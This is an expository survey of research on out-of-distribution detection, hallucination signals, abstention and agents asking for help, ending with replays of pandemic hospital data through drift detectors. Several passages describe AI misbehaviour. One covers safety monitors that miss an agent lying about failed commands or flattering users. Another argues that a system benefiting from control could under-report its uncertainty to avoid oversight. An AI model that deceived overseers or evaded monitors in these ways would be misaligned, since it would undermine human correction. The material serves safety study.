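*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides unfamiliar text into two kinds. In a background shift, the style or setting changes but the features that determine the label stay the same, as when a model trained on film reviews receives restaurant reviews. In a semantic shift, those features change, as when a news classifier receives stories on topics it was not trained on. The paper compares perplexity with a classifier's confidence, measured by its maximum softmax probability (MSP).

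| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Shift | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Short film reviews | Longer film reviews | Background | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Five news topics | Other news topics | Semantic | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Four encyclopedia categories | Other categories | Semantic | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Perplexity did best on the first pair, where an alarm would have been least useful because the film-review classifier was right on 94.4% of the business reviews, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews it was trained to classify. A newspaper report of a new kind of crisis looks more like the third pair, because its style is familiar but its subject is new.

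Repetition caused a different failure. When test examples had "and true is true" added five times, perplexity distinguished them from normal text with an AUROC of only 0.196. They usually scored as more ordinary than normal text because repeated phrases are easy for a language model to predict. An emergency notice that repeats its instructions could score as ordinary for the same reason. The models tested were small by current standards, with about 110 million parameters, but the averaging in the perplexity formula is the same for a model of any size.

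### Embedding distance and its threshold

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) represented each text with an embedding, a list of numbers computed by averaging a model's internal numbers over all the text's tokens. They then measured the embedding's Mahalanobis distance from the average embedding for the training data. Researchers use the same score for images.

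An operator usually sets the threshold so that 95% of normal texts fall below it. With 1,000 normal texts held back from training, the threshold would go between the 950th and 951st smallest distances. Any new text above it counts as unfamiliar. This keeps the false alarm rate at about 5% while conditions stay normal, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of unfamiliar texts.

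Ren and colleagues also tested a relative distance, which is the text's distance from the training data minus its distance from a broad sample of web pages. An article at a distance of 130 from the training data and 100 from the web pages scores 30, and a positive score suggests that the article is unfamiliar. They tried the original and relative distances on a model trained to summarise BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was to write "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary.

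The perplexity of the model's own output gave an AUROC of 0.42 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which is worse than guessing, while the relative distance of the output gave 0.96. Both measures did better on forum posts and dialogues, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.91 for perplexity and at least 0.99 for relative distance. In translation, the AUROC for perplexity ranged from 0.34 to 0.66 across nine test sets. The relative distance of the input reached 0.80 to 0.97 on eight of them, but only 0.39 on the ninth, a set of legal texts. Those texts shared more vocabulary with the training data than any other set did, so they may have looked familiar on the surface.

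In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) obtained near-perfect results with the pretrained model RoBERTa when the unfamiliar text came from a different kind of source. For example, a detector fitted to newsgroup posts flagged every text in a set of short reasoning exercises as unfamiliar. But when the unfamiliar texts were headlines from the same news site on topics the detector had not met, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55 and accepted 94% of them as normal. Random guessing would have accepted 95% at that threshold. Distance to the nearest training text did better, with an AUROC of 0.82, but still accepted 85%.

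Fine-tuning (training the model further on a particular task) reversed the pattern. It raised the AUROC on the new headlines to as much as 0.93, but the best fine-tuned version classified about a quarter of the reasoning exercises as normal. An operator therefore has to choose between a detector suited to new kinds of text and one suited to new subjects, or run both.

### Tests on newer detectors and models

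Averaging over tokens can hide an anomaly in an embedding, as it does in perplexity. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain average with a weighted average whose weights are learned. With a BBC summariser like the one above, Mahalanobis distance accepted 92% of CNN and Daily Mail articles as normal, compared with 13% for AP-OOD.

They also tested a small general language model, Pythia-160M, on text from several sources outside its training collection. Each detector's threshold accepted 95% of normal text. The table shows the share of unfamiliar texts that each detector also accepted.

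| Detector | Tweets | Articles about long COVID |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3% | 69% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 11% | 98% |
| AP-OOD | 2% | 40% |

All three caught most of the tweets, whose format is distinctive. Mahalanobis distance missed nearly all the articles about long COVID, a new disease, even though its AUROC for them was 0.755. A typical long-COVID article scored as less familiar than a typical training text, but not as unfamiliar as the strangest 5% of training texts, which set the threshold. This problem is likely to grow as models train on broader collections. Hofmann and colleagues add that developers of large models often keep their training data private, so an outsider may not know what counts as unfamiliar.

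The evidence for larger models is more encouraging. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study of the LLaMA family in which a detector based on the angle between embeddings was highly effective. The survey also reports that fine-tuning on familiar data can improve detection, which agrees with the headline results.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novelty scores would help a monitor catch kinds of misbehaviour missing from its training data. The basic monitor was a guard model, a classifier that judges whether a conversation is safe. Commercial guard models have already been trained on most known failures, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set and tested it on seven kinds of failure they had left out, such as extreme flattery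 and lying about failed software commands.

With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, which take little computation, raised that to 45.7%. In another model family, the best combination at 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a guard model about 20 times its size that had no novelty score. Yet the combined monitor caught only 0.7% of the lies about missing or failed commands. Feng and colleagues explain that only a few tokens in those conversations are unusual, so they have little effect on perplexity, which is averaged over many tokens.

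Adding novelty signals to the guard model caused false alarms on harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added. Including 20 Swahili examples in the distance detector's reference data reduced the 98.4% rate to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught as many real failures.

Adding unusual messages to the reference data is an easy remedy when someone has checked that they are harmless. But early in a crisis, the first strange messages may also look harmless. If staff added them too soon, the detector would treat later ones as normal, much as a moving baseline hides a slow rise.

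### Signals in the model's answers

An operator can also estimate a model's uncertainty from its output. The simplest measure is the probability of each token in the answer. Low probabilities may reflect uncertainty about the facts, or only that the same fact could be phrased in several ways.

Semantic entropy is a way to ignore differences in phrasing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed it to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary and incorrect answers. The method asks the model the same question several times and groups answers that imply each other. It then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, the formula is

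H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked when a damaged bridge will reopen. If five answers mean Monday, three mean Tuesday and two mean next month, H is 1.03. If all ten mean Monday, however differently worded, H is zero.

A review of medical uses, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence. However, semantic entropy can miss an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that in some datasets, nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. On two models from 2025, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77. The paper's own method, which uses the model's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities,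 reached 0.75 to 0.81. On questions with unanimous answers, the new method reached 0.59 to 0.67, while semantic entropy can do no better than guessing.

Unanimous errors are a particular danger in a crisis. If volcanic ash closed an airport and a model without access to current information were asked ten times whether the airport was open, it would probably say yes every time. The semantic entropy would then be zero, because every answer would come from the same outdated knowledge. This is concept shift, because the question is ordinary and only the right answer has changed.

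Some detectors learn from examples which signals inside a model indicate doubt. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) compares the pattern of uncertainty across an answer's tokens with that of answers known to be sound. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trains a small detector on the model's internal numbers. The detector worked well on the kinds of question it was trained on, but did poorly overall when trained on two sets of questions and tested on a third. A detector trained before a crisis would face at least as large a change between training and use.

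A model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human preferences encourages overconfidence, because raters often prefer fluent, certain answers to hedged ones. Stated confidence was a weak signal in experiments by Feng and colleagues, where a model rated its own certainty about whether each conversation was acceptable. That rating alone caught only 10.3% of the unfamiliar failures, and adding it to the guard model raised the share caught from 38.8% to 41.2%. The two together flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations, so a change of language alone rarely triggered them.

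A model's judgement of whether a statement is true may depend on familiar wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested P(True), the probability that a model assigns to a statement being true, along with detectors based on the model's internal activations. Both became worse at separating true statements from false ones as the researchers rephrased the statements in less familiar ways.

### Abstention and the reward for guessing

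A model's uncertainty protects users only if the model acts on it, for instance by declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading language models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer. Some questions have no known answer, some leave out necessary details or rest on a false premise, and some depend on outdated information. The last group most resembles crisis conditions.

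Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at this on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, which that training covers. These results describe models available by mid-2025. Developers have released several generations since, so the 24% figure is a poor estimate for a current model.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate because of the way developers train and grade them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would average 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6 points, and guessing would score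 better than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeded 75%.

Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards, and they doubt that extra tests for hallucination would be enough. If they are right, AbstentionBench could expose the problem but would do little to fix it while developers still compete on tests that reward guessing. Their argument explains why a model would tend to guess, but not how often a particular model will. A developer could also reward abstention during training regardless of how public tests are scored, though this would lower its scores somewhat.

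*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that better calibration would not remove false statements either. No rule determines some facts, such as who ate what at a particular lunch, so a model usually cannot work them out if they were not in its training data. Much of what people need to know in a crisis is like this, including which roads are open and which hospitals have beds, so the model has to look it up.

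### Reading that a crisis is under way

A language model with a search tool can read that a crisis has begun, which no statistical detector can do. In the clinic example, no calculation on fever and cough could reveal that a new virus had quadrupled the risk of needing intensive care, but a health agency's bulletin could. The impossibility proof does not cover this case, because it assumed that the monitor gets no outside information about outcomes.

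A drift detector needs a run of unusual cases, but a language model that reads the news may need only one reliable bulletin. The bulletin can also give the cause, which helps to identify the decisions at risk. For example, a new virus makes a forecast of hospital beds less reliable but probably doesn't affect the payroll system. Sometimes the news comes before the data change. If a government announces on Friday that a lockdown will start on Monday, a language model could warn the operators of an electricity forecaster over the weekend, even though the forecaster cannot read. The poor AUROCs for perplexity and embedding distance are not evidence against this approach, since neither score uses the meaning of a report as a reader does.

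The method depends on someone publishing an accurate report and on the model accepting it as true. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a language model that judged videos by their content labelled a real construction accident as fake because it rated the injury "highly improbable". With similar reasoning, it correctly labelled as fake a video claiming that an asteroid had hit the moon. It also cited the lack of reports from credible news sources, which was good evidence because such a collision would have been reported everywhere. But there may be little coverage in the first hour of a real crisis, and a model that reasons this way could dismiss the earliest true reports.

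Search can also make a model too responsive to news. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested language models' forecasts with and without recent news articles, and found that the models tended to give recent news too much weight compared with long-term trends. In one failure, a model changed its forecast to yes, with 65% confidence, after reading headlines describing a rise in tariffs to 150% as "likely". In another, news articles led a model to mistake the acronym MATS for a trucking show. A system that switched to cautious settings whenever headlines were alarming would raise false alarms, and many systems reading the same headlines might do so at the same time.

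These individual failures don't show how often a capable model would misread a crisis. Some have plausible remedies. For example, a model could give an official bulletin more weight than a headline, or check an unlikely report again after an hour.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

A model that recognises a crisis may still behave as before. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that when reasoning models were given unsolvable problems, their internal signals indicated that the problems had no solution, but the models often failed to say so and abstain. Testing only whether the models could recognise unsolvable problems would have overstated their safety.

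None of these studies follows a model from reading about an unprecedented event to taking more care because of it. A suitable experiment would give a model the same 100 requests with three sets of news: ordinary news, news of a crisis that affects the requests, and equally alarming news that does not affect them. Researchers would record whether the model identified the crisis and, separately, how often it checked facts, declined to answer or deferred to a person.

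Suppose the model mentioned the relevant crisis in 95 cases but deferred in only 12, compared with 10 under ordinary news. It would be recognising the crisis very well but barely changing its behaviour. If it instead deferred in 60 cases under both the relevant and the irrelevant crisis, it would be reacting to alarming language in general, and the extra requests would take up staff time without making the right decisions safer.

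An experiment that replays a past crisis could give the model hindsight. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, searches limited to articles from before a given date still returned some later ones, which occasionally revealed the answer. The model may also have read about the event in training. An invented crisis avoids both problems, but a model with search might find no other reports of it and reasonably conclude that it was fake. The experiment would need to use either a closed set of invented sources that agree with one another or a real event as it unfolds.

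## Experiments on agents that can ask for help

An agent that acts in a sequence of steps can ask for help before any of them, but a request is most useful before the step that does the damage. Researchers have tested the timing of such requests largely in video games, where mistakes are harmless and an expert always answers at once. Games also let them study agents that have learned the wrong goal and may have little uncertainty to prompt a request for help.

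### Why an agent can be certain of the wrong goal

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This can be hard to see from the score, because the coin often lies on the way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected 59.1% of the moved coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.5%.

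Each agent had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward to expect. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. An alarm triggered by a fall in expected reward would therefore not have reacted to the coin's new position. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. This mismatch between actor and critic might have triggered an alarm, but only after the agent had passed the coin.

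An agent's uncertainty usually means the spread of its probabilities over possible next moves, measured as entropy. If it gives 95% to running right and 5% to jumping, the entropy is 0.20, compared with 0.69 for an even split. An agent heading for the wall along a clear path will have low entropy whether or not there is a coin above it, because entropy measures how clear the next move is given the goal the agent has learned, not whether that goal is right.

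Ordinary training cannot correct an agent's certainty about the wrong goal if the right goal earns the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that produce the same behaviour in training but not in new conditions. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so agents were not penalised for being certain of the wrong one. An ensemble would probably not have helped either, because agents trained from different random starting points behaved the same way in the original experiments.

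More varied training helps. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a training method that doesn't require designers to know the wrong goal beforehand. But it requires some training levels in which the intended and wrong goals call for different actions, and a reliable reward in those levels. Designers may have neither for an unprecedented crisis.

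The CoinRun agent gained nothing by not asking for help. A more capable system that benefits from keeping control would have a reason to report low uncertainty even when it was unsure, so such a report would be weak evidence that it needed no help. This argument concerns incentives, which none of these experiments measured.

### Calling an expert in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave a CoinRun agent access to an expert, a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next move. The researchers tested each way of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels.

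Five of these methods were based on the agent's action probabilities: the probability of its most likely move, the probability of the move it chose, the raw scores behind each of those, and the entropy. Their thresholds were set using training levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever the probability of its most likely move fell below the 20th percentile from training. By construction, it would then ask on 20% of steps in training, and it asked on very nearly 20% of steps in the changed levels too. Other thresholds gave similarly matching rates. Moving the coin had hardly changed how often the agent was uncertain, so a drift detector that counted uncertain moves would have had almost nothing to detect.

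All five methods did better than no help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. A game character may be able to turn back at that point, but an agent in a crisis may not.

The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that fits the smallest possible sphere around representations of normal data and scores new inputs by their distance from its centre. It barely beat the action-based methods when applied to the raw picture, perhaps because the coin occupies so few pixels. It did better with the agent's internal features, but its requests for help did not correlate with the coin's appearance.

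Asking for help at random did as well as Deep SVDD and clearly better than the five action-based methods. Random requests are spread throughout a level, including the part before the agent reaches the coin. If the agent takes 40 steps to reach the coin and asks on a random 10% of steps, it has a 98.5% chance of asking at least once before it gets there. The improvement from asking is therefore evidence that the expert was useful, but not that the agent's uncertainty identified the right moment to ask.

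To see how much the timing could improve, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the changed levels themselves, which would not be possible before a real crisis. Both did far better than every other method. The controller given the raw picture asked for help on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when the coin was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

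The researchers suggest that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. If so, no threshold on those features could make the agent ask for help because of the coin. The evidence is indirect and comes from one game and one training algorithm, but it is consistent with the result for the classifier that could not tell dogs from cats because its training had never required it to.

### Learning when to yield control

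*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 19 environments: three grid puzzles, eleven video games and five robot tasks that involve moving objects. At every step, a coordinator decides whether the agent or a simulated expert acts, so the agent can regain control after the expert steps in. The agent never interacts with the expert during training.

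The benchmark deducts a fraction α of the average reward per step for each step under the expert's control. For instance, if the expert earns 10 points over 50 steps and α is 0.5, handing over the whole task earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. The benchmark scores each coordinator over a range of α values because the price of an expert's time varies.

The designers can't tune a threshold on conditions they haven't met, so they simulate the problem. They train a weakened agent on a few tasks, let the original agent act as its expert, and choose the threshold that works best for the pair. This worked well, and in most environments a threshold chosen with a perfect test on the new conditions did little better. But the simulation requires an estimate of how badly the agent will do in the new conditions, which nobody would have for an unprecedented crisis. The researchers also left out environments where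 they couldn't match the estimated level of performance.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and none came first in more than three. That count somewhat exaggerates the inconsistency, because many of the methods were close variants that would split the wins. Asking for help at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Scores based on the agent's action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, the reverse of the CoinRun result. An operator would therefore have to test both kinds of method on the intended task.

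A coordinator trained on the new conditions did substantially better than the best practical method in 10 environments. Better timing of requests for help was therefore possible, but simple thresholds on confidence or novelty did not achieve it. The benchmark also assumes that the expert's time is equally valuable at every step, whereas in a crisis it would probably become scarcer just as requests increased.

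### What theory can guarantee

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent must ask for help if a single mistake could be irreparable. At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the action to take. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. Even at 99.9% per step, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only 37%.

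Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help on an ever-smaller share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as time goes on, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and makes the safe action in each one independent of the others. An agent that seldom asks has no information about most sections, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and these risks accumulate.

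The guarantee becomes possible if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps a set of candidate rules and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers.
2. On a random share of steps, it asks the mentor and updates the weights.
3. On the other steps, it picks a rule according to the weights. If the input is too far from every recorded input for which the mentor chose the same action, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

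As the number of steps T grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps with a request for help approaches zero. That share falls very slowly when many features describe each situation. With n features, the settings in the proof make the share of steps with a random request equal to T^(−1/(4n+2)).

| Features | Random requests in a million steps | Steps needed for a 10% share |
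|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 251,000 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 720,000 | 10^42 |

Requests about unfamiliar inputs are in addition to these. A practical system could ask much less often, but it would lose the guarantee. The result supports combining random checks with novelty detection more strongly than it supports any particular staffing level.

It also assumes that the mentor is available at every step, answers before the agent acts and is almost always safe, and that the mentor's rule stays fixed. The earlier clinic example would violate the last assumption, because a doctor would start to treat patients with a fever and cough differently once the new virus arrived. The agent would already have an answer for those symptoms, so it would learn of the change only through its random requests for help.

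Another assumption, local generalization, is that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. The agent needs a measure of distance between inputs for which this is true. In CoinRun, two pictures can differ only in the few pixels that show the coin and still require different moves. If the agent's features leave out the coin, the pictures look the same to the agent and it doesn't ask for help.

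*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to agents whose actions permanently change the situations they meet later. Such an agent must also earn reward, so it can't stay safe by doing nothing useful. Its average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of requests falls towards zero. The proof still relies on local generalization, and its guarantees remain weak for short periods or for situations with many features, both of which a crisis is likely to involve.

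### Questions from language model agents

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents built on language models, which can ask questions in words, do so when they need to. The researchers removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of a set of database and programming tasks. If an agent asked about one of these facts, it received the answer. If it asked anything else, it was told the question was irrelevant. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of the missing or obscured facts it asked about.

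| Model | Database: all facts given | Database: must ask | Gaps asked about | Programming: all facts given | Programming: must ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The fall in solved tasks overstates how poor the models' judgement was, because a model had to find every gap to succeed. A model that found each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, would find all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would do so at least once 36% of the time, close to the 39% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the best model still missed more than a third of the gaps. Developers have released newer models since, and the ability seems trainable. When the researchers rewarded a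 smaller model for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

Agents that ask for help often do so well into a task. In 100 sessions per model on vaguely specified office tasks, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%. Asking late is dangerous if the agent has already taken an action it can't undo, but it isn't always a mistake, since some gaps in the instructions appear only during the work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data but only 11% from the instructions alone.

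When agents don't ask, they often act on an assumption. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent was told to share notes with someone the user barely knew, and it left the setting at full access. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of models that plan for robots, counted 964 cases in which a model picked one of several plausible objects and proceeded as if the choice were certain.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) proposes a system that lists several readings of the user's goal and scores how much the best next action differs between them. If the best action is to delete a file under one reading and to archive it under another, the score is 0.69 and the agent should ask. If the best action under both is to open the folder first, the score is zero and the agent can continue. Unlike the entropy of the CoinRun agent's moves, this score measures doubt about the goal, but only if the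 right goal is on the list.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the largest record of agents asking for clarification in everyday use. It analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

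Those questions matter more as users approve fewer steps. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching.

Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments, may ask needless questions, and can be affected by product features in how often it asks. Claude itself classified the sessions, nearly all of which were about software. Most stops weren't signs of alarm. In 35% of them the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it sought to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

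An agent can ask more questions on complex turns and still miss more of the questions it should have asked. Suppose 5% of simple turns and 40% of complex turns needed a question, and the agent asked one in 5% of simple turns and 16% of complex turns. It could cover every simple case that needed a question, but at most two-fifths of the complex ones. Complexity also differs from unfamiliarity. A large programming project may closely resemble the training data, while a one-line change to a hospital's admission rule during an epidemic may look so simple that the agent doesn't ask about it.

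## Pandemic data replayed through drift detectors

Hospital records from 2020 contain a large shift that was real rather than simulated. To test a detector on them, researchers train a model on patients from before the pandemic, freeze it, and give it later patients in the order they arrived. They run the detector alongside the model and check when it would have raised an alarm. They know roughly when the shift began, so they can judge how long the detector took to respond. The records also include patients' outcomes, so the researchers can check whether the model became less accurate.

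### Chest X-rays in Ontario

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. A classifier looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The most sensitive detector combined the images with the classifier's outputs:

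1. It takes 500 images from one 30-day window as the baseline and 500 from a later window, with a 30-day gap between the two.
2. A network trained to compress X-rays reduces each image to 512 numbers, and the detector adds the classifier's 14 outputs.
3. The detector calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is large when images resemble others in their own window more than they resemble those in the other window.
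4. It shuffles the images between the windows many times and recalculates. If 30 of 1,000 shuffles give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.03. Anything below 0.05 counts as drift.

The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, barely changed during the first wave. The detector flagged the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay.

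Some of that delay comes from the design. Ten days into a change, only about a third of a 30-day window reflects the new conditions. The pandemic also kept patients away, and the researchers widened any window that held fewer than 500 images. A detector that waits for a fixed number of cases will slow down in any crisis that brings in fewer patients. The baseline also moved forward with the calendar, as in EARS, so a wave that lasted long enough would have become the baseline.

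Sensitivity depended heavily on sample size. In a separate test, Kore and colleagues replaced a growing share of the later images with images of men. With 500 images in each set, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40% of the images. If half the patients were men to begin with, the share of men would have risen from 50% to 70%, which staff would probably notice without a detector. The hospitals produced about 4,000 usable X-rays a month on average, so collecting a sample that large would take about a month, and longer during a lockdown.

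The pandemic alarm came from samples of only 500, which suggests that COVID-19 changed the X-rays much more than the extra men did. But the researchers didn't correct for repeated testing, and a monthly test at 0.05 produces a false alarm about once every 20 months.

The detector was also more sensitive to added younger patients than to added older ones. With 4,000 images, it responded when 5% of the later images were extra patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients aged 65 and over it responded only at 30%. Part of the reason may be that the 5% addition nearly doubles the younger group's share, from 6% to about 11%, while the 30% addition raises the older group's share from 62% to about 73%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern, since it did not hold for inpatients and outpatients. A disease that mainly brings in older people might therefore take longer to detect.

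The steady AUROC is weak evidence that the classifier was unaffected. If its AUROC for one finding dropped from 0.85 to 0.71 and the other 13 stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.01. The labels came from software that read radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote could have affected them. Another replay, *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024), used a language model to label X-rays from Massachusetts General Hospital. It had to leave out several findings that the model labelled inconsistently, including consolidation, which Kore and colleagues list as part of the typical appearance of COVID-19.

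### Where accuracy fell

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) studied 82,402 visits to an emergency department in Southampton, England. Their model predicted which patients the hospital would admit. Its AUROC was 0.856 before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020 and 0.826 from then until the end of April. Given 1,000 pairs of one admitted and one discharged patient, the model would rank the discharged patient as more likely to be admitted in about 30 more pairs than before the lockdown.

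The AUROC did not fall significantly in the first weeks of March, although by then fewer people were walking in and the average patient was older. With 850 visits in a week and half the patients admitted, the margin of error is almost 0.03, about as large as the entire fall, so weekly figures could easily miss it. Simpler measures changed far more. Duckworth and colleagues cite a 57% drop in emergency attendances reported by the National Health Service for April 2020, which a count of patients would have shown.

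Average precision, another accuracy measure, moved in the wrong direction by rising during the pandemic. It reflects how many of the patients flagged for admission are admitted. Suppose a model catches 75% of admissions and wrongly flags 20% of the patients who go home. If the hospital admits 300 of 1,000 patients, 225 of the 365 flags are right, or 62%. If it admits 500, and the model still catches 75% of admissions but now wrongly flags 25% of the others, 375 of 500 flags are right, or 75%. The model has become worse at its task, but a larger share of its flags are right because more patients are admitted.

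Duckworth and colleagues also tracked SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction and can be calculated without knowing outcomes. Breathing rate became more important to the predictions in March 2020, but its importance had also peaked the previous December, possibly because of flu. An alarm set to catch the March peak might have gone off in December too.

The clearest decline was in Munich. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* tested 269 models that predicted death after surgery. Their mean AUROC fell from 0.92 in the first three months of 2020 to 0.87 in April and May. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to average precision, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The death rate stayed at about 1%, so it cannot explain that fall. Neither training only on the latest six months of data nor giving recent data more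 weight prevented the decline. But the April and May figures are based on just 22 deaths. The decline was not peculiar to one model, but testing 269 models on the same 22 deaths doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few.

Many inputs to the Munich models also changed in April and May, so a drift detector would have had changes to detect. But it might have raised an alarm between January and March, when the models still worked well. Among patients with a recorded health grade, the share in the third of five severity grades was 20% in the older data, 25% from January to March and 26% in April and May. The paper's test found no significant change in the grades before April, but a rise from 20% to 25% among some 4,000 patients is more than eight standard errors. Staff had started to record the grade for more patients, which may explain the rise.

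### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within two weeks. The drift detector applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's outputs, so it needed no labels once in use.

The detector found no shift when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years. When they moved a 14-day window through the records one day at a time, it found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Combining several months had probably diluted a few abnormal weeks, just as a yearly calibration report can hide a disastrous week.

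By April 2020, hospitals already knew there was a pandemic. A drift detector could still have helped them decide which models to check first, but only if it responded to changes that affected those models.

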